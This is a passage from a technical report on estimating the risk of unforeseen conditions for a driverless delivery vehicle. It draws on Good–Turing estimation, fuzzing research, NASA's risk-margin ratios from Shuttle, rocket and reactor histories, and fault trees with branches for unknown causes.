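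If a condition named in advance never occurred in n hours, the "rule of three" puts its probability below about 3/n per hour with 95 per cent confidence. For the vehicle's 10,000 hours, that is 0.0003 per hour. But the operator is worried about the most common unseen type, and cannot name it. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives a limit for that type which holds however many types there are. For 10,000 hours the limit is about 0.001 per hour, and it applies to each unseen type separately, not to their total. For the total, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) follows a software-testing convention that, when no type has occurred exactly once, treats the number of such types as one. For the vehicle, this would give an estimate of 0.0001 per hour instead of zero.

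### A Bayesian rule for new types

The accident investigators could not update their catch-all because they had no likelihood for it. "The next hour will be of a new type" is easier to handle, because it describes an event that has already happened 60 times in the log. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers a person who knows none of the objects she is about to sample. She cannot have beliefs about particular objects, but she can have beliefs about whether the next one will repeat an earlier one. Under one well-known rule, after n draws that produced k different types,

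P(next type is new) = (αk + θ)/(n + θ)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α.

When θ is positive, the rule works like an urn that starts with one black ball of weight θ. Drawing a black ball means meeting a new type. That ball then goes back with another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. A drawn coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour. So θ sets how strongly the person expects new types at the start, and α sets how much each new type raises her expectation of more.

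The result depends heavily on α. Augustus De Morgan's rule of 1838 sets α to 0 and θ to 1, and gives the vehicle a probability of 1/10,001, or 0.0001. Raising α to 0.25 gives 0.0016, and raising it to 0.5 gives 0.0031. The log can help to choose α, because under this model the share of types that have occurred only once tends towards α as the log grows. In the log that share is 15 out of 60, or 0.25. Setting α to 0.25 brings the Bayesian answer very close to the Good–Turing one. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, shows that the two approaches correspond exactly, at any sample size, if the probabilities of the types come from the distribution that this model assumes. The agreement should not count as independent confirmation, since both figures rest on the same 15 types.

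The rule assumes that only the counts matter, not the order in which the types appeared. Fifteen rare types that all turned up in the last month give the same result as fifteen spread over the whole period, although the first case should worry an operator more. The rule also assumes that new types never run out, which is pessimistic for a fenced test track but probably about right for a street.

If the supply of new conditions is endless, more driving reduces the missing mass slowly, although the long tail makes it easier to estimate. With α at 0.25, a tenfold reduction takes about 22 times as many hours, or 215,000 in this case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that expose a vehicle's weaknesses have a heavy-tailed distribution, developers may be unable to afford to find enough of them, even when all the evidence about known hazards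 is favourable.

### Software testing as species discovery

Engineers have used these estimates most in software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares it to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species corresponds to the path it takes through the software and whether it causes a crash.

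His main example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that new paths had become more likely.

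Böhme argues that the estimate also gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash. If no input has crashed the software yet, any future crash belongs to an undiscovered species, so a crash cannot be more probable than a discovery. That is correct, but if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three gives a much lower limit. After 63.6 million inputs without a crash, the probability that an input causes one is below about 0.05 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. Likewise, if nobody was injured in the vehicles' 10,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0003 injuries per hour, a fifth of the estimated missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to reveal anything new.

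The same counts give a rough idea of how many species are missing. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found. For the vehicles this is 225/10, or 22 to 23 unseen types, each occurring about once in 15,000 hours on average. The estimate tends to be low. In the test of libjpeg-turbo, the estimated total after one day was about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

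Part of the trouble may be that this fuzzer adapts during the test. When an input reveals a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and generates more inputs from it, so later inputs come from a different distribution. Böhme knew that this violated his assumption, but found in tests on six programs that the estimators still performed reasonably well. Three years later, however, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, and that an engineer who trusts them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that this happens because the probability of finding a particular bug rises during the test, so the early inputs make the software look safer than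 it is. Experiments with another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, showed the same underestimate.

An operator does something similar when it extends its service to a new district because the first one went well. The log has no data from the new streets, so the estimate of 0.0015 may be far too low for them. Targeted testing can make the estimate too high, because vehicles sent to look for odd conditions will record more rare types than ordinary deliveries would. The operator should keep separate counts for ordinary deliveries, targeted tests and each new district.

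### When several new things arrive together

A single input can run thousands of pieces of code, and many of these pieces run only together. Lee and Böhme give the example of an imaginary program with one long, rarely used branch. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once. The hundredth input enters the long branch and raises that number to 1,021. The Good–Turing formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21. This is an estimate of how many new pieces of code the next input will run, not a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

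Their remedy, adapted from work by Ma and Chao on Chinese poetry, is to count the inputs that contain at least one such piece of code. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight real programs, using 20 one-day runs of a non-adaptive fuzzer. They took the true discovery rate from a further period of testing. The median error of the new method was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery rate fell to 1 in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. Under the new method, the test would have stopped 20 minutes late, while the Good–Turing estimate did not fall that low within 24 hours in any run.

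Neither method accurately estimates the probability of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the new method's average error was between about 40 and 350 times the true probability, and the Good–Turing error was between about 120 and 3,600 times. Both methods' estimates were too high, as expected, because most new code contains no bug. For fuzzers that adapt, one existing correction gave discovery rates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and Lee and Böhme's own version was typically too high by a factor of about 30.

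The operator faces the same choice if an hour can contain several conditions. Suppose a street festival brings confetti, trailing cables, loud music and a temporary ramp within one hour, and each occurs only once in the data. If the 15 rare conditions came from six hours, the chance that the next hour contains anything new is about 6/10,000, or 0.0006. The figure of 0.0015 is a fair estimate of the number of new conditions per hour, and *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) derives a confidence interval for it that does not require a large sample. For safety purposes, the higher figure is the more cautious choice.

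### Coverage without frequencies

Developers of automated vehicles more often report how many of their planned scenarios they have tested. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that even 100 per cent coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They want the probability of failure in a scenario picked at random from real operation, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios in which the vehicle fails. An operational design domain defines which conditions are allowed but not how often each occurs, so those probabilities cannot be calculated from it.

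Suppose the vehicle fails in one of the 6,561 combinations. That combination might occur once in a million hours if it is a full load on the steepest hill in the heaviest rain, or every day if it is a light load on a flat street in drizzle. A coverage report would be the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team could remove many of these without making the system noticeably more reliable.

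Scenario testing can yield an estimate of risk if the testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs. An operating log gives those frequencies for the kinds that have appeared, and the missing mass is the total probability to assign to those that have not.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to machine-learning systems, which may be unreliable in situations that appear only a few times in their data. Their "blind-spot mass" is the total probability of all states that occur fewer than τ times in the data. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. They applied the measure to wrist-sensor data used to recognise the wearer's activity and to records of 275 hospital admissions. In both cases, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

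The 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on how finely the data are divided into states. In one public set of sensor data, Pal and colleagues began with 14 activities, then added sensor tilt to get 44 states and movement intensity to get 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, and the 95 per cent comes from a still finer division. In the hospital data, 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave few codes with five patients. The results also do not use the Good–Turing estimate that the paper recommends. They take each state's share of the data as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. With τ equal to 1, the estimated blind-spot mass would therefore always be zero.

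A simple correction uses the Good–Turing estimate, under which the total probability of the types that have occurred r times is about (r + 1)f₍ᵣ₊₁₎/n, where f₍ᵣ₊₁₎ is the number of types that have occurred r + 1 times. The probability of all types with fewer than five occurrences is therefore about the share of hours that belong to types with one to five occurrences. If 15, 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the vehicles' types occurred one, two, three, four and five times respectively, the result is 59/10,000, or 0.0059. The uncorrected method stops at four occurrences and gives 0.0049.

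### Seasons, storms and severe conditions

Ten vehicles collected the 10,000 hours in about four months, none of which was October. A hundred vehicles could have collected them in less than two weeks. The formula would give the same estimate for both logs if their counts matched, because it uses the number of hours but not the dates. An operator that wants an estimate for the whole year needs hours from the whole year, however large its fleet.

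Consecutive hours are also not independent. When a storm floods an underpass, all ten vehicles may meet the flood several times each. The log may then contain 30 hours of flooding from a single storm, so the formula does not count flooding as a type seen only once. Counting by day reduces this error. If 30 types appeared on only one of the 125 days (the 15 that occurred in a single hour and 15 more that occurred repeatedly on the same day), the expected number of new types is 30/125, or 0.24, per day. The hourly estimate of 0.0015 gives only half as many, 0.12 over the fleet's 80 hours per day. Days can also depend on each other, since a heatwave may last for weeks.

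The missing mass also does not reflect severity, since a brass band and a sheet of black ice each count as one new type. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen state. Severe conditions can be very rare and still dominate the risk. The operator would need about 300 million injury-free hours to show from driving alone that injuries occur less than once in 100 million hours. Operating data can support such a target only when combined with something else, such as a proved limit on the harm each encounter can do.

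### Attributes nobody recorded

A more serious problem is that the software assigns each hour to a type using only its recorded attributes. Even with unlimited data from every season, it would count two hours as the same type if they differed only in something nobody recorded.

Suppose the fleet drives through a whole year and meets wet leaves in one hour in 2,000, or about five times in 10,000 hours. The log has no field for leaves, so the software files these hours with hundreds of others under "asphalt, light rain, mild, dusk", and they add nothing to the number of types that occurred once. After a million hours, the Good–Turing estimate may fall almost to zero, while the vehicles still meet wet leaves in one hour in 2,000. The method measures how close the log is to being complete in a given vocabulary, so it cannot detect that a condition is missing from that vocabulary.

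Böhme acknowledges a version of this limit. His guarantees hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the analysis can recognise. Most fuzzers do not vary the operating system or the date, for example, so they will not reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February. Pal and colleagues note that merging states can lower the blind-spot mass but never raise it, so a figure from a coarse description is a lower bound on the figure from a finer one. Failing to record an attribute also merges states, even if nobody decided to merge them.

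Two hours should count as the same type if the differences between them don't affect whether the vehicle stops in time. Judging that takes some understanding of how the vehicle can fail, and recording everything does not remove the need for it. If the operator defined types by the full camera image, every hour would be unique, all 10,000 types would have occurred once, and the estimated missing mass would be 1.

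In braking, any cause has to act through speed, braking delay, deceleration or detection distance, so the operator can define types by bands of these quantities instead of by cause. Wet leaves would then appear as a new type, "friction between 0.15 and 0.25", even if nobody had thought of leaves. With types defined this way, the missing mass includes unconceived causes, as long as they act through something the vehicle measures.

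The operator has to take measurements in circumstances where the hazardous condition would affect them. A friction coefficient of 0.2 still allows a deceleration of nearly 2 m/s², so a vehicle that normally brakes at 1.5 m/s² will slow down on wet leaves just as it does on dry asphalt, and its log will look normal. To detect the low friction, the operator could have each vehicle brake hard once an hour when nobody is near. A braking test would not detect the effect of low sun, which shortens the distance at which the vehicle detects people. That requires recording how far away each person was when the vehicle first detected them, and finding out separately about the people it never detected.

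## Estimating unlisted risk from the record of earlier systems

A fleet of ten delivery vehicles will never log 300 million hours, so an operator who wants a figure for the unlisted risk has to borrow experience from elsewhere. The best source is the accident record of earlier systems whose builders also calculated a risk and later found out what they had missed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, worked out how to use that record for NASA. They compare two probabilities for one system at one date. The known risk is what a good analysis would have calculated from what people knew at the time. The total risk is the best estimate anyone can make now, after the accidents. Dividing one by the other gives a factor

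K = total risk / known risk

and K − 1, which they call the margin ratio, is the risk that the analysis would have missed, as a multiple of the risk it would have found. They then propose adding a margin of the same proportion to the calculated risk of a new system.

Spacecraft projects already reserve part of their budget, schedule and permitted mass for surprises, but at the time of the study NASA's policies required no such margin for the calculated probability of killing the crew. The original cost estimates for Apollo, the Shuttle, the Hubble telescope and the James Webb telescope were too low by factors of 3 to 4.6. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the causes of those overruns, such as optimism and underestimated complexity, also make calculated risks too low. Errors in calculated risks are harder to notice than overruns, which become obvious during the project, and can go unsuspected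 for decades.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the Shuttle's final risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The calculated chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from its two fatal accidents. Challenger broke up in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in a booster and burned into the fuel tank. Columbia broke up in 2003 because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. For these two kinds of failure, they replaced Hamlin's high probabilities with the low ones from the same assessment for the final, improved Shuttle. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight to 1 in 42, so K was about 3.5. K was about 5 just before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's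 last, and about 3 before the 87th. Hamlin found that the total risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, so the rise from 3.5 to 5 presumably means that engineers were reducing the risks they knew about but had not improved the seals or the foam.

The known risk in this calculation is a reconstruction, since nobody in 1981 had calculated 1 in 42. It assumes that a careful analyst before 1986 would have thought the old seals as safe as the redesigned ones. Actual estimates from the time varied widely. In 1982 one consulting firm relied on engineering judgement and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm made more use of failure data and put it at about 1 in 35. Measured against 1 in 12, the first estimate was too low by a factor of about 80 to 800 and the second by a factor of about 3.

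K also depends on the period it covers. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, quotes a report by NASA's inspector general that says the Shuttle's managers believed the risk was 1 in 100, and learned years later that it had been 1 in 10 on the early flights. That makes K equal to 10. But Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* puts the risk that Shuttle crews actually faced at 1 in 70, which is about the average over the whole programme (two losses in 135 flights). With that figure, K is only 1.4. Anyone who borrows a value of K therefore has to check which two risk figures were divided to get it, and which flights they cover.

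Twenty-four successful flights did little to correct the managers' view of the risk. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 12 per cent if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, and 56 per cent if it was 1 in 42. The successes therefore favoured the lower risk by less than 5 to 1, but according to one account that Benjamin and colleagues cite, they gave NASA enough confidence to start fine-tuning the design.

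### Rockets and reactors

Uncrewed rockets have failed far more often than the Shuttle, so they provide more data. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, and 21 of the 75 flights that made up their first five launches each failed, or 28 per cent. Over all 3,665 launches the failure rate was about 7 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most such declines to the removal of faults that the designers had not known about or had underrated.

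The drop from 28 to 7 per cent exaggerates how much a typical rocket improved. Each rocket contributes five flights to the early figure, but the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family alone accounts for 1,573 of the 3,665 launches in the overall figure, and operators tend to keep flying the rockets that work. If each of the 15 rockets counts equally, the overall failure rate is 12 per cent and the improvement is a factor of 2.3 instead of 4. (That may be too low, because a few of these rockets had flown so seldom that their overall rate is mostly an early rate.)

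Benjamin and colleagues estimated K separately for three rocket families. K was about 10 for Soyuz and Molniya, which the Soviet Union built in a great hurry at the start of the Cold War, and about 3 for the American Atlas, which engineers developed under somewhat less pressure. It was close to 1 for Delta, whose designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of its first ten flights. The order is plausible, but the values are rough. Most of the rocket programmes never carried out a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to estimate the known risk from the way the failure rate fell over time. Other analyses of the same launches gave quite different initial failure rates, some higher and some lower.

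The total risk of all three families and of the Shuttle fell at a similar pace. Benjamin and colleagues fit it with the curve

P(N) = P₀e^(−0.018N)

where P₀ is the risk at the start and N is the number of flights. The risk halves every 39 flights or so. They explain the common pace by a common policy, which was to find and remove the cause of each failure as soon as it had happened.

Hamlin, however, found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than along a smooth curve. On the curve, the risk would have fallen by more than a third over the first 25 flights, but it barely changed. The redesign after Challenger then reduced it by about 40 per cent. Later, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam, and the total risk unexpectedly rose by about 80 per cent.

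This matters to an operator who plans to shrink its reserve as its operating hours increase. Hours without an accident are some evidence that the risk was already low, but they do not lower it. The rockets became safer because people investigated failures and changed the design, and doing the same on a residential street would mean learning from injuries. The operator could learn the same lessons with less harm from near misses if it investigates them as thoroughly. Flights also cannot be converted into hours of delivery, because a launch tests nearly everything in a rocket at close to full load and an hour of gentle driving in May does not test a vehicle that hard.

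In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full probabilistic risk assessment, put the chance of an accident that melts the core of an American nuclear reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Since two of the three happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, Benjamin and colleagues suggest that when the study appeared, total risk was between 4 and 10 times the predicted risk.

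Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. If the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents in that time would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4 per cent, so the prediction was probably too low. But a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 12 times the predicted rate, which includes the ratios for both Delta and Soyuz. Two of the accidents also happened outside the United States, at reactors the study did not cover.

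The count also depends on some debatable choices. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, although by their own count it involved three core melts. Counting each melt would raise the ratio from 4 to between 6 and 7. They also classify Fukushima as a known risk, which leaves Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as the two surprises. Three Mile Island was a surprise because the 1975 study had not considered the control room's lack of adequate diagnostic equipment, and Chernobyl was one because operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Fukushima alone gives a rate of accidents from known risks of 1 in 15,000, which is close to the prediction.

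They concede that some people would say Fukushima's risk was underrated, and that a single accident cannot settle the matter. A thesis on the case, *Evaluation of Epistemic Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, supports that view. The plant's risk assessment did not consider that an earthquake combined with a tsunami could start an accident, and it underestimated how high a tsunami could be. It also treated the simultaneous failure of several emergency generators as negligibly unlikely, but the flood disabled 12 of the 13. The thesis adds that one such accident could still lie within the uncertainty the assessment had stated. Moving Fukushima to the other column leaves the overall ratio at 4, because that ratio compares all the accidents with the prediction. But it leaves no accidents from known risks, and so no evidence that the 1975 study estimated even those risks correctly.

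### The margin table

Benjamin and colleagues use these cases, along with some data on aircraft, army equipment and human error, to derive a table of suggested margins for systems that have not yet gone into service. "Stretched technology" here is short for their longer phrase, which covers new technology, new combinations of old technology, designs scaled beyond anyone's experience, and parts so tightly linked that a fault in one can spread to others.

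| Margin ratio (K − 1) | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, Soyuz and Molniya after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no stretched technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Stretched technology, with either moderate time pressure, safety no higher a priority than cost and schedule, and fairly hierarchical management, or significant time pressure, safety first and inclusive management | Atlas, first 75 flights; the Shuttle, if it had had its later improvements from the start |
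| About 4 | Stretched technology, significant time pressure, safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors |
| Up to 9 | Technology stretched well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

At least one of the values is cautious. According to the paper, Delta's total risk was roughly equal to its known risk, which would make its margin ratio 0, not 1.

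To apply the table to the delivery vehicle, suppose the company has never run anything without a driver, has promised to start before Christmas, gives the launch date as much weight as safety, and makes most decisions at the top. This matches the fourth row, where K is 5. NASA (2014), which includes the same table in its *System Safety Handbook*, divides the acceptable total risk by K to get the highest known risk a new system may have. If the operator will accept a total risk of one injury per 100 million hours, the risk calculated from listed causes must be no more than one per 500 million hours. The remaining four fifths, or one injury per 125 million hours, is the reserve for unlisted risk and anything the engineers have underrated. A margin ratio of 2 would relax the limit on known risk to one injury per 300 million hours.

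The company should not choose the row itself, because three of the criteria concern its own management, and managers who put the schedule ahead of safety are unlikely to report doing so.

The acceptable total risk also has to be set first. In one of the handbook's worked examples, for a crewed flight to low orbit, NASA derives that total from what seems achievable. It multiplies the early Shuttle's known risk of 0.02 by a K of 2, then by 0.2, the chance that the crew dies even though the new spacecraft has an escape system, and gets 0.008. It then divides by the same K to get a limit of 0.004 on calculated risk. Because K cancels, any other value would have given the same limit. In that example, the margin makes the agency more candid about the total but doesn't require the builder to do anything more. It would if NASA had first decided, on other grounds, how much risk to a crew is acceptable.

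A multiple of the known risk is an odd measure of what an analysis has missed. For the collision hazard this report began with, the vehicle's engineers have a proof that a collision cannot happen within the permitted ranges. The known risk is then zero, and multiplying it by four still gives zero. To use the table, the engineers have to calculate a risk from faults that the proof assumes don't occur, such as failed brakes or a dead sensor. It isn't obvious why a sensor's reliability should determine how much risk to allow for an unlisted condition such as leaves.

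Benjamin and colleagues defend the ratio because many safety measures are general. After Columbia, NASA began to inspect each Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the same inspections reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Better displays in a reactor's control room help operators in many kinds of accident. Such measures reduce the known and the unknown risk together, so the ratio stays roughly constant. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for a narrow fix. A second sensor of the same type mainly protects people from the failure of the first, whereas a lower top speed also protects them from slippery surfaces that nobody has listed. If the second sensor halves the known risk, engineers who apply the ratio would also halve their reserve for unlisted hazards such as leaves, even though the sensor does little to reduce that risk. After a narrow fix, they should leave the reserve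 unchanged.

NASA describes the margin as a best estimate, whereas its margins for mass aim at high confidence and its reserves for cost aim at 70 per cent confidence. The missed risk could therefore well exceed the margin. NASA also says that its example is meant to illustrate "a method and manner of thinking", not to argue for particular values. It rules out using the factors with a limited analysis that knowingly omits important sources of risk, which would exclude many of the analyses that people most want to correct.

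### What the ratio measures

A more basic difficulty, which Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the Shuttle's record contains hardly any unlisted causes. NASA knew before Challenger that the seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter, but it underestimated both dangers. Benjamin and colleagues think most of the true unknowns had been eliminated before the first flight, because the launch vehicle borrowed heavily from the older Titan rocket and NASA had tested the new parts extensively.

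The Shuttle's K of 5 is therefore evidence about underrated conditions, such as the first rain after a dry month, but poor evidence about unlisted ones, such as leaves. Engineers who have already put pessimistic values on all eight attributes would count underrating twice if they added the full margin. On the other hand, a design without a predecessor like Titan may have more unlisted causes than the Shuttle did, and we cannot tell how many from the Shuttle's record.

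Two further biases affect K in opposite directions. The total risk includes only risks that have been discovered, so if the Shuttle had a third serious flaw that nobody noticed, Hamlin's figures leave it out and K is too low. But researchers have most reason to reconstruct the risk of programmes that had a disaster, and those programmes are likely to have had unusually large hidden risks, which makes a typical K look too high. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

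The known risk, which K multiplies, may be less reliable than K itself. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, review exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plant from the same source data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public often differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and in the extreme case by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues conclude that such totals are not accurate enough to compare with a target. With differences this large, it hardly matters whether the margin ratio is 2 or 4. An operator would probably learn more by paying a second team to repeat the analysis without seeing the first result. Using a ratio also rewards the wrong team, because the team that reports the lowest known risk gets the smallest margin.

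### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli build the allowance into the risk model instead of adding it at the end. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes, then breaks those down further. They add an "unknown causes" branch at each level. For the vehicle, the top event might be "fails to stop in time", with branches for weak braking, late detection and unknown causes. Weak braking would have its own branches for worn pads, wet asphalt and unknown causes, and the leaves on the road would fall under unknown causes.

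If P_K is the probability of failure from the known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes and P_T the total, and if the two sets of causes are independent, then

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

The last term corrects for counting twice the cases in which both occur. Solving for the unknown part gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

With a known risk P_K of 0.1 and a total risk P_T of 0.3, P_U is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Since nobody knows P_K or P_T exactly, Everett and Dezfuli give each a probability distribution. In their example, P_K has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and P_T has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. P_U then has a mean of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

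That result also assumes that the two probabilities are perfectly correlated, so if the known risk is near the top of its range, the unknown risk is too. The causes can still be independent. A badly run maintenance depot could make both worn pads and unheard-of faults more likely, even if a worn pad on a given day is no evidence of the other faults. Everett and Dezfuli also see the case for no correlation, but they leave it aside because the mathematics is much harder.

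For rare accidents, the formula is almost a simple subtraction. If vehicles like this one fail to stop in 10 of every million emergencies, and the listed causes account for 2 of those failures, then P_U is about 8 in a million. The denominator changes this result by only about 0.0002 per cent. The reliability of the estimate depends mainly on where the figure for the total came from.

Everett and Dezfuli estimate the total risk from prior judgement about systems of the same type. A team whose lists missed something in two of its last ten projects has good grounds to suspect another omission, even if it has no idea how often the new vehicle will fail. Everett and Dezfuli are therefore wrong to argue that their method asks for nothing special, on the grounds that someone with no opinion about the total would have no reason to suspect unknown causes. Their example of such a judgement is better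 than this argument. The failure rate of launch vehicles has never settled much below 1 in 200, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new rocket will do better than 1 in 500. Rockets have failed often enough to support that judgement, but for slow driverless vehicles the total would be mostly an expert's guess, subject to the usual biases.

To reconcile the judged total with the calculated risk, they introduce a completeness factor,

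C = P_K / P_T

which is the share of the total risk that the analysis has found. It is the reciprocal of K, so the Shuttle's factor of 5 before its 25th flight corresponds to a completeness of 0.2. In the example they give C a distribution with a mean of 0.3, and use Bayes' theorem to revise the total in the light of the known risk. A known risk of 0.1 and a completeness of 0.3 suggest a total of about 0.33, which is already close to the 0.3 that the experts started with. The example therefore doesn't show what would happen if the two judgements conflicted, and that is when an assessor would most need the method.

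The revision also has a technical weakness, because Everett and Dezfuli treat the calculated distribution of P_K as if it were 100 independent measurements. This keeps the known risk very close to 0.1, even though the analysts had acknowledged a standard deviation of 0.05. A hundred draws from one team's analysis reflect only that team's knowledge, and the exercises that Rae and colleagues reviewed show how much a second team's results might differ.

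Even with rough numbers, the branches are useful because they show where a team thinks the unknown causes are. Engineers have a century of experience with brakes and very little with software that detects people, so the software branch should get more of the reserve and more of the testing. A long run of successful stops can also reduce the unknown branches, though it would change almost nothing in a standard risk assessment. But the team has to judge a total for every event it breaks down, and these judgements have to be consistent with one another. Ten modest allowances at the bottom of the tree can easily add up to more than anyone's estimate for the event at the top.

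Where nothing better is available, Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting with a non-informative prior, which favours no particular value, and updating it with whatever evidence can be found. This is too imprecise to be useful for very rare harms. If every probability of injury per hour between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible, 10,000 hours without an injury bring the estimate down to about 1 in 10,000 per hour. That is 10,000 times the operator's target, and a good vehicle and a bad one with the same record would get the same estimate.

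### Choosing a comparison class

Both methods need a set of earlier systems that resemble the new one, but problems can arise even when there are many, as an earlier paper shows. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, asked whether the rocket could become reliable enough to carry astronauts. They considered a conventionally calculated risk "scant evidence" of the actual risk and relied on flight records instead. Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times before failing on its 19th flight, when a strut certified for a load of 10,000 pounds apparently broke at 2,000. Everett and Dezfuli assumed nothing about the rocket's initial reliability, but based its likely rate of improvement partly on the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV.

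The forecast was a reliability of 93.8 per cent for the next flight and 95 per cent by the 40th. To meet NASA's requirement for crew safety during ascent, the rocket needed a reliability of about 99.3 per cent, assuming that an escape system would save the crew in 85 per cent of failures. The paper estimated only a 6 per cent chance that the rocket would be that reliable by its 40th flight. Falcon 9 went on to fly more than 300 times before its next failure in flight, in 2024, although another one exploded on the launch pad in 2016. Earlier rockets were a sensible class to choose, but the forecast based on them still made Falcon 9 look a good deal less reliable than it turned out to be. This error was on the safe side, but the method doesn't guarantee that errors will be.

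NASA faced the same question in March 2026, when reporters asked about the risk of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon then planned for April. Before the uncrewed Artemis I in 2022, the agency had put the chance of losing the Orion spacecraft at 1 in 125, according to KRDO. Its managers declined to give a number for Artemis II. Wall reports that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets have succeeded on their first flight only about half the time, and that a programme with regular launches might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. Artemis II was a second flight, but it came more than three years after the first, so he placed its risk somewhere between the two.

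A range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 is too wide to help decide whether to launch, and its upper end depends on which rockets count. In the table that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, 5 of 19 systems failed on their first launch, or 26 per cent, which is about half of Honeycutt's figure. The Artemis rocket also uses engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's, so someone could argue that it belongs with Delta and other improved versions of older designs. According to Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*, Honeycutt told reporters that he thought the mission was "in a much better position" than the historical average. He may well have been right, but the people in charge of a new system nearly always have reasons to think it better than its class, as the Shuttle's managers did.

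He also doubted the calculated risks, for a reason that bears on K. NASA's models rank meteoroids and orbital debris as the greatest danger to crews, but both Shuttle disasters began during launch. Two accidents are too few to refute the ranking, but they suggest that the largest entry in a risk model may be the one easiest to model.

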